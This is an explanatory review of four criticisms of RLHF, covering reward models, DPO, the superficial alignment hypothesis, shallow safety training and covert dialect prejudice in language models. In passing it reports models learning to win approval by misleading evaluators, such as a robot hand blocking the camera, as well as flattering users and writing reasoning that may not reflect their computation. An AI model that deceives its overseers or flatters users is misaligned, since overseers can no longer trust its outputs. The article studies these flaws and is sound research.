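# Four criticisms of RLHF: prescribed speech, hidden reasoning, unrepresentative preferences and lost creativity

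## How RLHF works and where the four objections arise

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the first model learns to write answers that the second model scores highly. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the modern form of the method to work from 2017, in which Paul Christiano and colleagues trained software agents on Atari games by asking people to choose between stretches of play. Researchers began applying the method to language models in 2019, and OpenAI named RLHF as the training method behind ChatGPT when announcing the system.

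Critics object that RLHF teaches a model to speak in a prescribed way without changing its stable tendencies to act, hides how the model reaches its answers, serves preferences most people do not share, and narrows creative work. Each of these four objections concerns a particular step of the training.

### From base model to assistant

Training starts from a base model, which has learned only to predict text, most of it from the web, so it continues whatever text it is given. Lambert gave Llama 3.1 405B, a base model from Meta, the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It completed the sentence with George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida, an executive order and some notes on the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped. Post-training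 is all the training that turns a base model into an assistant, and RLHF is one stage of it.

Later developers modeled their training on InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as annotators, the people who write, compare or rate answers to supply training data. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), annotators wrote example answers for about 13,000 prompts, and the base model GPT-3 learned to imitate those answers. For about 33,000 prompts, annotators then ranked between four and nine of the models' own answers from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a better and a worse answer. Much of the method's appeal is that ranking is easier than writing, since most of us can tell a good summary from a poor one more easily than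 we can write a good one.

The pairs train the reward model, a language model with its last layer replaced so that it outputs a single number r for each answer. The link between that number and people's choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, an old statistical model of paired contests:

P(y1 preferred to y2) = sigmoid(r(y1) − r(y2)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. Only the gaps matter, since adding ten to every score changes no prediction, so the scores rank answers but don't set a level at which an answer counts as good. Reward models also predict people's choices only roughly. Ouyang and colleagues split their annotators into groups and found that reward models predicted the choices of people in their training groups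 72.4% of the time, and those of people outside them 69.6% of the time. The annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so the models had little room to improve.

In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model answers a fresh prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm (in InstructGPT, proximal policy optimization or PPO) shifts the model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. No person takes part in this loop. The quantity that the algorithm tries to make as large as possible is

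expected reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

The second term is the KL penalty. KL divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. Here it is the logarithm of the trained model's probability for an answer divided by the starting model's, averaged over the trained model's answers. The penalty exists because the reward model learned from a limited range of answers and becomes unreliable outside it. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an early systematic survey of the method's flaws, note that without such a penalty language models often learn to produce nonsense that scores well. The constant β sets how strongly the penalty discourages moving away from the starting model.

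This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) set out in *Direct Preference Optimization*:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Here π_ref(y) is the probability the starting model assigns to answer y. The ideal trained model's probability for y is π_ref(y) multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then rescaled so that the probabilities of all answers add up to 1.

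If two answers start at 50% each and have rewards of 1 and 0, a β of 0.5 gives them factors of e², about 7.39, and 1, so the better answer rises to about 88%. With a β of 0.1, the better answer's factor is e¹⁰, about 22,000, and it rises to over 99.9%. When β is 0.5, the penalty keeps the better answer well below 100%. Going from 88% to 100% would raise the expected reward from 0.88 to 1, but it would also raise the KL divergence from 0.33 to 0.69, so the expected reward minus β times the divergence would fall from 0.72 to 0.65.

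A reward gap of 1 means that annotators would pick the better answer 73% of the time. With β at 1, the model would also produce that answer 73% of the time. At any lower β, the model favors it more strongly than the annotators do.

The starting probability also matters. If the better answer had started at 1%, it would reach only 7% with β at 0.5, but 99.6% with β at 0.1. An answer that the starting model never gives stays at zero whatever its reward. Real training only approximates this solution, but the formula shows that the result of RLHF depends heavily on the training stages before it.

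### DPO, AI feedback and verifiable rewards

Developers now surround RLHF with related methods, and several of them inherit its problems. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, comes from rearranging the solution above. The reward of an answer equals β times the logarithm of π*(y)/π_ref(y), plus a constant that is the same for every answer to a given prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between rewards, so the constant cancels, and the reward model can drop out altogether. DPO takes each pair and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting model. It needs no separate reward model and no sampling of answers during training. Because DPO pursues the same objective from the same kind of data, any complaint about who supplied the comparisons or how they are added up applies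 to it with equal force. (Preference training, in what follows, means any method that learns from comparisons, RLHF and DPO included.)

In AI feedback, a language model replaces the human annotator. It receives instructions and a pair of texts, and its choice between them is recorded as a preference. Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2024) describe this procedure in *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?* and cite an estimate that it costs a tenth as much as human annotation. People still write the instructions, and the judging model learned from human text, so human judgement still shapes the data, but less directly. AI judges vary considerably in how often they agree with humans. Casper and colleagues collected three experiments in which the two disagreed up to 10%, 22% and 46% of the time.

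Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) does not use preferences. A program compares a mathematical answer with the known solution, or runs code against tests, and the result is the reward. This works only where a program can check whether an answer is correct. For open-ended tasks, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains, some developers now write a rubric, a list of explicit criteria for quality, and have a language model grade the response on each criterion and combine the grades into one reward.

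Most current recipes mix these ingredients. According to Lambert, Tülu 3 used about a million examples for SFT, about a million pairs for preference training, and some 10,000 prompts for RLVR. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, put far more weight on RLVR and added preference reward models in a final round of reinforcement learning that also included reasoning problems. By 2026 several developers were training separate specialist models and then distilling them into one; Moonshot's Kimi K3 used nine specialists. The makers of the leading closed systems, including ChatGPT and Claude, have not published full recipes, so outsiders cannot say how large a part RLHF still plays in them.

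### Where each objection enters

The reward model receives only a prompt and an answer. Two models that write the same answers therefore receive the same reward, even if different tendencies produced those answers and the models would behave differently on prompts that training never covered. The objection that RLHF only prescribes speech arises from this. Its supporters can cite the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all it knows before post-training and that alignment mostly teaches it a format. Casper and colleagues add that even a perfectly correct reward can train the wrong goal if that goal happened to coincide with the intended one during training. However, reinforcement learning changes the same weights that the model uses for everything else, and nothing in the objective limits the change to how the model speaks. Experiments are needed to determine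 whether the change goes further.

Annotators can also reward only what they can see. Casper and colleagues describe a robotic hand that was supposed to grasp an object while people judged it from flat images. It learned to place itself between the viewer and the object, where it looked as if it were grasping the object. In text, a confident tone or a persuasive explanation can mislead annotators in the same way. An annotator can judge whether a model's written reasoning is plausible, but cannot see the computation that produced the answer and so cannot reward the reasoning for matching it. The objection about hidden reasoning arises because annotators can therefore approve reasoning that is not true. It applies less to RLVR when the program scores only the final answer, since training then does not directly reward explanations for pleasing anyone, though it does not require them to be accurate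 either.

The complaint about unrepresentative preferences concerns the reward model, which gives each reply a single score for everybody. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure aligned GPT-3 only with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their annotators and researchers. A more representative group would not solve the problem, because standard reward models treat disagreement as noise around a single true score. Suppose 60% of people prefer one reply and 40% another. The Bradley-Terry formula turns that split into a reward gap of 0.41. If β is 0.1 and the starting model gives both replies equally often, the ideal model gives the majority's reply 98% of the time. Comparisons also don't record how strong a preference is. In an example from Casper and colleagues, one kind of answer is always worth 1 to the evaluator, while another is worth 10, but the evaluator recognises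 its value only 40% of the time and otherwise sees 0. Comparisons favour the first kind, although the evaluator's own faulty ratings of the second average 4.

The loss of creativity is the objection most closely tied to the mathematics, since the exponential factor concentrates probability on the highest-scoring responses. This is sometimes desirable. Casper and colleagues observe that an assistant that is 90% sure the answer is "yes" should say "probably" every time, rather than "yes" nine times and "no" once. But a request for a story has no single best reply. The formula keeps two equally rewarded stories in their original proportions, so it narrows the range of stories only when their rewards differ. Typicality bias, annotators' tendency to prefer familiar text even when quality is equal, would create such a difference.

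Casper and colleagues divided such problems into tractable ones, which better practice within RLHF could address, and fundamental ones, which would need another method. They classed mode collapse (where answers concentrate on a few likely ones) and the choice of representative annotators as tractable. The problems they called fundamental included misleading answers that win approval, goals that fail to carry over to new situations, and the attempt to represent a diverse society with one reward function.

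Their survey appeared in 2023, when RLHF was the main method of post-training and DPO had been published only two months earlier. Much of the reinforcement learning now uses RLVR instead. Reward models have changed too. *C2* (2026) describes systems that reason before they judge a pair of answers, and it trains a judge that can reject a poor rubric. These changes help most with careless or inconsistent grading. Somebody still has to choose the criteria, and a judge that reads only the answer can't tell how the model produced it any better than an annotator can.

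### The problem of attribution

Casper and colleagues reported that models flatter their users' opinions and that ChatGPT models had become more politically biased after RLHF, but wrote in both cases that the cause, or RLHF's share in it, remained unclear. The same uncertainty applies to much of the evidence on all four objections. A base model and its finished assistant differ by every stage of post-training, so comparing them measures the combined effect of all those stages. Isolating RLHF's effect requires comparing the model just before and just after that stage.

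Annotators preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of plain GPT-3 85% of the time, and to those of GPT-3 after SFT alone about 73% of the time. Only the second comparison measures what RLHF added. The effect is still large, but annotator preference is also what RLHF trains for.

Most developers do not release the intermediate versions. The main exceptions are Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, both from the Allen Institute, and studies of these models trace different effects to different training stages. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested how often OLMo 2 7B failed to recall information from its prompt. In 400 trials, failures fell from 194 to 58 after SFT, then only to 49 after DPO and 48 after RLVR. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) found that confident errors in Tülu 3 8B peaked after RLVR, at 3.83% of answers. That was 13.7 times the base model's rate and 37% above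 the rate after DPO, which implies that most of the rise had happened by the end of DPO.

The size of the model can also affect which stage narrows it more. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured how widely the output probabilities of OLMo 2 spread at each stage. SFT narrowed the 7B version more (42.3%, against 20.5% for DPO), while DPO narrowed the 13B version more (25.6%, against 14.9% for SFT). RLVR can narrow a model too. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) found that Tülu 3.1 did better on competition mathematics after RLVR than before it when given 16 attempts at each problem, but worse when given 256.

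These releases are also limited because their preference stage uses DPO, which is not RLHF in the strict sense. *Beyond Surface Alignment* therefore also examined a public pipeline in which DPO and PPO start from the same SFT model. On story writing, SFT caused the largest drop in spread. DPO then lowered the measure from 2.35 to 2.17 and PPO lowered it to 2.19, so DPO is a fair stand-in for RLHF, at least on this task.

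Comparing a model before and after one training stage doesn't show what that stage would have done if the earlier training had been different. In Tülu 3, *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) found that odd habits learned in SFT grew or shrank through DPO and RLVR with no clear pattern, and generally did not disappear. For *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), Liu, Xu and colleagues varied the earlier training directly. They trained three base models on survey answers from pairs of demographic groups, varying each group's share of the data from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. They trained the models in five ways: SFT alone, or SFT followed by DPO, by GRPO (a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several sampled answers with one another), or by both in either order. On questions that the training data covered, all five made the models more lopsided than their data.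 DPO followed by GRPO had the smallest effect, while GRPO followed by DPO had a strong one. In a further test on one of the models, a second round of SFT on balanced data removed a slant that the first round had taught. DPO on the same balanced data barely changed the model, so anyone who examined only the finished model could have blamed DPO for a preference that came from SFT.

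## Whether preference training changes more than style

The idea that RLHF only teaches a model how to talk draws much of its support from the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues proposed in *LIMA* (2023). The hypothesis is that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities before post-training, which then teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". People who cite the hypothesis against RLHF often conflate three claims: that post-training adds no new knowledge, that it adds no new skill, and that it leaves the model's values unchanged. Zhou and colleagues argued for the first two. Their hypothesis doesn't mention values, and we can infer little about how a model will act from evidence that it learned no new facts.

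### What a thousand examples can do

If post-training mostly selects a format, a small number of examples should be enough. Zhou and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta, on 1,000 prompt-answer pairs, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. They took 750 of the pairs from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, wrote 200 themselves and drew the other 50 from an existing dataset. Crowd workers compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other assistants on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's answer as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Google Bard's in 58%, and that of DaVinci003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, in 65%.

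In trials with a smaller model, more varied prompts and better example answers improved the model's answers, but a sixteenfold increase in the number of examples alone left the scores flat. Adding 30 sample conversations to LIMA's training raised the share of excellent replies in dialogue from 45.2% to 76.1%. Thirty examples seem too few to teach a model conversation, so it must already have had most of the ability.

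The comparison with DaVinci003 doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF, because the two models also differed in their base model and data. The percentages also count ties in LIMA's favour, and people preferred GPT-4 outright 57% of the time. Zhou and colleagues did not apply RLHF to LIMA, and OpenAI's annotators had clearly preferred InstructGPT to the version with SFT alone. LIMA therefore shows that a small amount of SFT can achieve a lot, but not that preference training adds nothing.

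### Where a base model and its assistant differ

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for more direct evidence by comparing base models and assistants one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The assistant first wrote a complete answer to a question, always choosing its most probable next token. At each position, the researchers gave the base model the question and the answer up to that point, then checked where the base model ranked the assistant's next token.

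Across 1,000 questions, the assistant version of Llama 2 7B chose the base model's top-ranked token at 77.7% of positions and one of its top three at 92.2%. The tokens outside the top three were mostly stylistic, such as "However", "Thank", "Remember" and words that begin an apology or a refusal. The two models mostly agreed on factual tokens. For example, in an answer about a dog breed, the base model's top choices already included "Chihuahua" and the details of its size. The models differed most at the start of an answer and less as it went on.

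These figures make the models look more similar than they are in use. The base model is always continuing text the assistant wrote, so the assistant's earlier choices influence its predictions. On its own, it would soon write something different. If the models had an independent 77.7% chance of agreeing at each position, they would match for ten tokens in a row only 8% of the time. Counting tokens also treats them as equally important, though a single "cannot" can reverse an answer.

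Lin and colleagues found much the same pattern in two assistants trained with SFT alone, so it is not unique to RLHF. One of them, Mistral 7B Instruct, answered that Facebook had not changed its corporate name, although its base model could give the new name. Post-training can evidently make a model worse at stating facts it has already learned.

The same researchers then tried to turn base models into assistants without further training. Their prompt, URIAL, combined general instructions with three sample questions and answers, about 1,000 tokens altogether. OpenAI models graded the responses from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and safety. The base Llama 2 70B averaged 3.33 with a plain template and 4.74 with URIAL, while the RLHF version averaged 4.67. At 7B, the RLHF version scored higher than the base model with URIAL, 4.47 to 4.33.

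This is impressive for a prompt, but the sample answers followed the style of ChatGPT and similar assistants, and Lin and colleagues attributed one feature of that style, its frequent use of lists, to human feedback. So URIAL may show only that a prompt can easily copy a style that preference training has already produced. They also cautioned that coding, mathematics and interactive agents might still require training. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) accepts that much of the difference between base models and assistants lies in a small set of stylistic tokens, but argues that reasoning ability may be less superficial.

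### What the preference stage adds in skill

In *Lecture 9*, Lambert recalls that by about 2023 RLHF had a reputation as "just style transfer". He argues that this undervalues style, because people value it for its own sake and because the way a model presents information is closely tied to the information itself. His course shows answers from Tülu 3 70B and two sizes of OLMo 2 before and after DPO. The SFT versions tend to write one block of prose, while the DPO versions keep the same facts but put the definition first and arrange the rest under headings and in numbered lists. This helps a reader find a particular fact sooner, which is an improvement even though DPO has not added to the model's knowledge.

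Lambert's other reply is that careful preference training also improves skills, and he cites Tülu 3 among his examples. He is one of its makers, but its developers published scores after each stage, so others can check the claim. For the largest version, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, reported these results:

| Test | What it measures | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
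| AlpacaEval 2 | Chat answers, as rated by a judge model | 30.4 | 49.8 | 51.4 |
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 82.4 | 85.0 | 86.0 |
| HumanEval | Coding, ten attempts per problem | 95.7 | 97.2 | 95.9 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 93.6 | 94.2 | 95.5 |
| MATH | Harder mathematics | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 |
| PopQA | Recall of facts | 55.7 | 55.4 | 55.5 |
| Safety | Average of six tests | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 |

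DPO raised the average over all ten tests (the other three are MMLU, BigBenchHard and a stricter version of HumanEval) from 77.5 to 79.6. Nearly all of that gain came from AlpacaEval, and the average of the other nine rose only from 82.7 to 82.9. Instruction following and coding improved a little, and factual recall did not change. One of the two mathematics tests improved, while the other, MATH, fell and recovered only after RLVR. Lambert's summary that this stage improved mathematics, coding and instruction following is too generous for the 405B model.

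Even the modest gains may come partly from imitating other models, as well as from preferences. Lambert and colleagues built their preference pairs by comparing the SFT model's answers with those of other language models. When another model's answer was preferred, DPO pushed Tülu 3 towards that model's text.

Lambert doesn't claim that the gains are automatic. He quotes Alibaba's Qwen team, who reported in 2023 that DPO improved human ratings while lowering benchmark scores. The makers of Olmo 3 had to choose between versions that did best in judged chat and versions that did better in mathematics, code and reasoning, and they released one of the latter. In April 2025, Meta instead entered a version of Llama 4 specially tuned for chat in Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes. Its long, enthusiastic answers full of emoji took it to second place. Meta released a different model,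 which later ranked far lower. Lambert himself says developers have only partially outgrown the "just style" critique.

### Putting the hypothesis to a test

Some of this disagreement comes from the words "knowledge" and "capabilities", which Zhou and colleagues did not define. If a base model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts and the finished assistant solves it every time, one person will say that training added a skill and another that it brought one out. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace the words with a quantity. They ask how much information somebody must add to a model before it reaches a given score on a task:

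C(T, δ | θ) = the length in bits of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T when it can use the model's weights θ

The program can contain a prompt, some training examples or a small set of adjustments to the weights, all compressed. Standard software libraries don't count towards its length. The hypothesis is then that many tasks that would be very complex without a model need only a short program once a pretrained model is available. Vergara-Browne and colleagues plot the best score they can reach at each program length, without setting a cut-off for "short".

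On GSM8K, none of the three base models solved more than 29.6% of the problems unaided. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised Olmo 3 32B's score to 72.2%, and a 151-kilobyte program raised it to 78.4%. In English-to-French translation, a similar method using about 500 bytes raised Olmo 3 7B's score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with reference translations. These amounts are tiny compared with the terabytes of text used in pretraining, which favours the hypothesis.

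They also compared the same models before and after post-training. The best GSM8K score they could get from the pretrained Olmo 3 7B was 67.6%, which took a program of about 625 kilobytes. For the smaller SmolLM3, the score kept rising until the program reached about 6.2 gigabytes. After post-training, programs longer than about a kilobyte made little difference. Post-training made the ability much easier to reach. It also raised the best achievable score, from 58.4% to 82.8% for SmolLM3, so it is too strong to say that post-training as a whole adds no new skill.

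The framework addresses some criticisms of the hypothesis. Raghavendra and colleagues objected that a few examples do not bring a model to its best performance. This is consistent with the new definition, since a higher target score may need a longer program. Chen and colleagues found that retraining only a model's output layer was not enough for reasoning tasks and concluded that reasoning was not superficial. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that retraining the output layer is an inefficient way to adapt a model, and that other methods reach higher scores with shorter programs.

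Every reported length is an upper bound, because no procedure can compute the true shortest program. Both models' post-training data included the training sets for GSM8K and IFEval, which could account for part of the change. The comparison also covers post-training as a whole, so it doesn't show how much of the change came from the preference stage.

As a rough bound, each choice between two given answers in preference training carries at most one bit, so a million choices carry at most 125 kilobytes in total. That is enough to steer a model but can convey very few facts. The answers themselves can add much more information, especially when another model wrote them.

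However, a short program can have large effects. The instruction "refuse every request" takes up a few dozen bytes and would change almost everything an assistant does. So even if the task-complexity test shows that training adds little information, it doesn't follow that training leaves values unchanged.

### Safety training and the opening words

Of the topics in this research, safety training comes closest to the question of values, since it concerns what a model will and won't do. The early experiments suggested that a few examples could be enough here too. Only 13 of LIMA's thousand training examples dealt with harmful requests, yet the model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. In Lin and colleagues' tests, the safety score of Llama 2 7B rose from 1.57 with a plain template to 4.29 with three sample answers and 4.97 with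 eight, close to the RLHF version's perfect 5.

To find out where in an answer safety training acts, researchers feed the same text to the trained model and its base model and compare their predictions at each position k:

KL(k) = the average, over many examples, of Σ p_trained(v) · log(p_trained(v) / p_base(v))

The sum runs over every possible next token v, given the prompt and the text before position k. Suppose the trained model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 99% and the base model gives it 10%, with the rest going to a single alternative. The divergence at that position is about 2.2. If the trained model gives a later word 60% and the base model gives it 55%, again with a single alternative, the divergence there is only 0.005. The KL penalty in RLHF is the sum of these divergences over all positions in the trained model's own answers.

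Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured how far the assistant versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B diverged from their base models along the text of harmful answers. The divergence was far higher over the first few tokens than later on. On a set of 330 harmful requests, the Llama assistant opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of those requests. Starting its answers with the opening words of a refusal reduced that to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the wording. The base model had already learned from ordinary text that people who begin by refusing usually go on refusing, so training needed to change little beyond the opening.

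Qi and colleagues trace this to both main stages of training. In SFT, people write responses that refuse from the first word, and hardly anyone writes an answer that starts out harmful and then turns into a refusal. In RLHF, the reward model scores only what the model produces. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces the later parts of a harmful answer, so training does little to make them less likely.

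*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical explanation for why nearly all of the learning in SFT and DPO happens at the beginning of a refusal. The more uncertain the model is at a position, the more that position affects the training update. After the first words of a refusal, the base model can already predict the rest.

Qi and colleagues compared base models with finished assistants, so their measurements can't separate the effects of RLHF from those of SFT. When they added training examples in which an answer begins harmfully and then switches to a refusal, the effect extended further into the response and the safeguards often became more robust.

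Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, obtained a deeper effect from preference training itself. They first cleaned two widely used sets of comparisons. In one, most of the preferred answers were unsafe, because annotators had only marked the safer of two bad options. They then ran DPO on three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters, all with earlier safety training removed. One version used the pairs in random order. The other went from easy pairs to hard ones in three stages, and after each stage the current model became the new reference from which DPO measured change.

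Their measure, suppression, is the logarithm of an unsafe token's probability before training minus the logarithm of its probability afterwards. Averaged over positions 20 to 100, it was 3.3 with ordinary DPO and 9.0 with the staged version. If these are natural logarithms, a typical unsafe token became about 27 times less likely with ordinary DPO and about 8,000 times less likely with the staged version. Harmful responses on three outside safety tests fell from 23.5% with ordinary DPO to 9.9% with the staged version. For kinds of harm that were rare in the training data, they fell from 29.7% to 7.5%.

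Preference training therefore need not have a shallow effect. In this study, ordinary DPO already affected answers well beyond the opening words, and the staged version strengthened the effect throughout the answer (total suppression roughly tripled) instead of shifting it towards the end. The evidence is narrow, however, because the researchers trained only small add-on weights and measured suppression on unsafe answers from the same source as the training data. *SAVeR²* (2026) describes another method, which rewards reasoning about safety through verifiable checks. The paper reports that the trained model diverges strongly from the starting model throughout its answers to safety prompts, but changes little on general ones.

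None of this settles whether a model's values have changed. A model that had acquired an aversion to causing harm could assign the same probabilities in all of these tests as one that had learned to avoid certain kinds of text. Some evidence suggests that training can have lasting effects that don't show in a model's current behaviour. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that later fine-tuning can undo aligned behaviour, but that models then relearn it faster than they first learned it. A purely cosmetic change would be unlikely to speed up relearning, though their experiments used SFT and whatever remains after the behaviour is undone need not be a value. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a review of 373 studies, conclude that the claim that safety training changes a model's output without fully changing its internal representations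 is still a hypothesis about particular models and interventions.

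## What remains inside the model when its speech changes

Much of the research on this hypothesis concerns racial and political prejudice. Some researchers ask a model directly about a group, then compare the answer with the judgements it makes when nobody mentions the group. Others compare the model's internal activity before and after training. They have found that training left much in place, but it is harder to tell whether what remained is a prejudice or only knowledge of one.

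### The same message in two dialects

The best-known evidence comes from *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024), which adapts the matched-guise test. In that test, people hear the same message in two dialects and judge the speakers, so any difference in the judgements reflects an attitude to the dialect.

Hofmann and colleagues used tweets in African American English and translations of them into standard American English. One pair begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and "I am so happy when I wake up from a bad dream". The researchers put each version into a prompt such as *A person who says "…" tends to be*, which never mentions race, and recorded the probability that the model gave to each of a list of adjectives. The score for an adjective x is

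q(x) = the average, over all pairs, of log( p(x | African American English version) / p(x | standard version) )

If a model gives "intelligent" a probability of 1% after the first version and 2% after the second, that pair contributes −0.69 to the score. A positive score means the model links the adjective more strongly with African American English. The researchers averaged over 2,019 pairs and several wordings of the prompt, and got similar results from a second set of tweets whose meanings did not match. To measure overt stereotypes, they replaced the tweets with the words "Black" and "white".

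They tested 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Asked overtly, GPT-4 linked African Americans most strongly with "passionate", "intelligent" and "ambitious". From the dialect alone, its strongest associations were "suspicious", "aggressive" and "loud". Of the 12 models, only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were trained with human feedback, and for both, the top five overt adjectives were all positive and the top five covert ones all negative. The models' covert stereotypes were more negative than any that psychologists have recorded in Americans since 1933.

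The dialect also affected the models' decisions. In an imaginary trial where the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7% of the time if the tweet was in African American English and 62.1% if it was in standard English. Hofmann and colleagues also tested Appalachian English and deliberately garbled text, and the results did not support the explanation that the models simply penalize all nonstandard writing.

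The study's preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), compares GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 to find out what human feedback had changed. It gives the average favourability of each model's top five adjectives on a scale from −2 to 2. The overt average rose from −0.22 to 1.05, while the covert average did not change significantly (−1.15 to −1.03). The gap between them more than doubled, from 0.93 to 2.08, because the overt associations improved.

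Hofmann and colleagues also write that models trained with human feedback show stronger covert prejudice. Their comparison doesn't support this, since the strength of the covert stereotypes rose only from 0.153 to 0.187, a difference well within chance. It doesn't show that covert prejudice stayed the same either, because with so few prompts a moderate change could have been missed. They treat the comparison as isolating the effect of human feedback, but GPT-3.5 had also been through supervised fine-tuning.

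Their explanation for the split is plausible. Most people know that overt racism exists, so developers filter it from training data and annotators reject it. Far fewer people notice prejudice against a dialect, and nobody had built a step to remove it. If both answers in every pair treat speakers of a dialect the same way, the reward model can't learn to penalise the prejudice.

### Preference training on a known base model

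Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, avoided the problem of attribution by doing the training themselves. They trained the base model Llama 3 8B on Anthropic's public comparisons of answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. They used DPO, a related method called ORPO that needs no reference model, and RLOO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each sampled answer's reward with the average reward of the others. RLOO used a reward model, so this part of the study tested RLHF in the strict sense.

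They then plotted each adjective's dialect score against its favourability. A model unaffected by dialect would produce a flat line at zero. The base model produced a curve, with very favourable and very unfavourable traits linked to African American English and neutral traits to standard English. All three methods preserved the curve's general shape, although ORPO altered it most. Overt associations changed more easily. The covert pattern also survived DPO on another base model, Mistral 7B, which had started with a quite different curve. Training for three passes instead of one, or on two other sets of preferences, brought little improvement. Nearly every version still linked less prestigious jobs with African American English when the tweets did not match in meaning.

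When the researchers ran DPO directly on the base model, the average covert score for traits rose by 0.175, so the average trait became about 19% more likely after the African American English version relative to the standard one. When they ran SFT first, DPO raised the average by only 0.053, or about 5%. Barnhart and colleagues conclude that SFT "calcifies" a model's biases. DPO may also have had less left to change, since a model that has already learned to answer like an assistant starts closer to the preferred answers.

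This is better evidence than the GPT-3 comparison that covert associations can survive preference training, but it reproduces only part of Hofmann and colleagues' result. In these models the top overt adjectives for African Americans also remained unfavourable, so the training did not produce the polite speech it is supposed to produce. Meta's own Llama 3 Instruct, with far more post-training, came closest to a flat line, but nearly all its scores fell below zero, meaning it linked most traits, good and bad, with standard English. The final version of *Aligning to What?* also words its conclusions more softly than the workshop abstract, which stated that in most cases RLHF worsened both kinds of bias or left them relatively unchanged. The final paper describes the changes as marginal and says that bias worsened in some cases.

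The researchers trained only small add-on weights in this study, and full training might have changed more. The comparisons also weren't designed to reduce dialect prejudice, so the remaining bias shows how narrowly preference training generalises, but training aimed at that bias might still remove it.

To address the second limit, Barnhart and colleagues had GPT-3.5 translate about 75,000 of the comparisons into African American English. Training on these moved the scores somewhat towards that dialect but did not remove the pattern. But the translated pairs still trained the model to be helpful and harmless, not to treat two speakers equally.

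### Dialect studies from 2026

Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, tested more recent assistants: Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model. Using the same 2,019 pairs of tweets, they asked each model for ratings from 1 to 5 on 12 traits such as intelligence, politeness and laziness. All three models rated the standard versions higher on the positive traits and lower on the negative ones. Most differences were small or moderate when the models rated one tweet at a time. On articulation, the gap was between 0.59 and 0.69 standard deviations. When a model rated both versions together, as it might when ranking job applicants, the gaps generally widened, by about half on average for DeepSeek-V3.

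Llama sometimes gave both tweets the same rating but assigned different probabilities to it. For example, it was more likely to give African American English a low score for intelligence, even when the final ratings were similar. A user who saw only the ratings would not have noticed the difference.

Kondapally and colleagues found that naming the dialect in the prompt often made the bias worse, especially in side-by-side comparisons, though for two of the models the bias was somewhat smaller when they rated tweets one at a time. They present this result as contrary to Hofmann and colleagues. But Hofmann and colleagues named a race and showed no text, while Kondapally and colleagues named a dialect and showed a tweet written in it. A model may avoid negative generalisations about Black people and still mark down a sentence labelled as African American English. Kondapally and colleagues also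 asked models to rate the tweet's content rather than its author, and some of the traits they used, such as sophistication, are hard to separate from formality.

The researchers then targeted the covert bias directly by fine-tuning Llama to give each African American English tweet the rating it had given the standard version. When the model rated tweets one at a time, the gap narrowed for about half of the traits and widened for several others. The results were also mixed when it compared tweets side by side.

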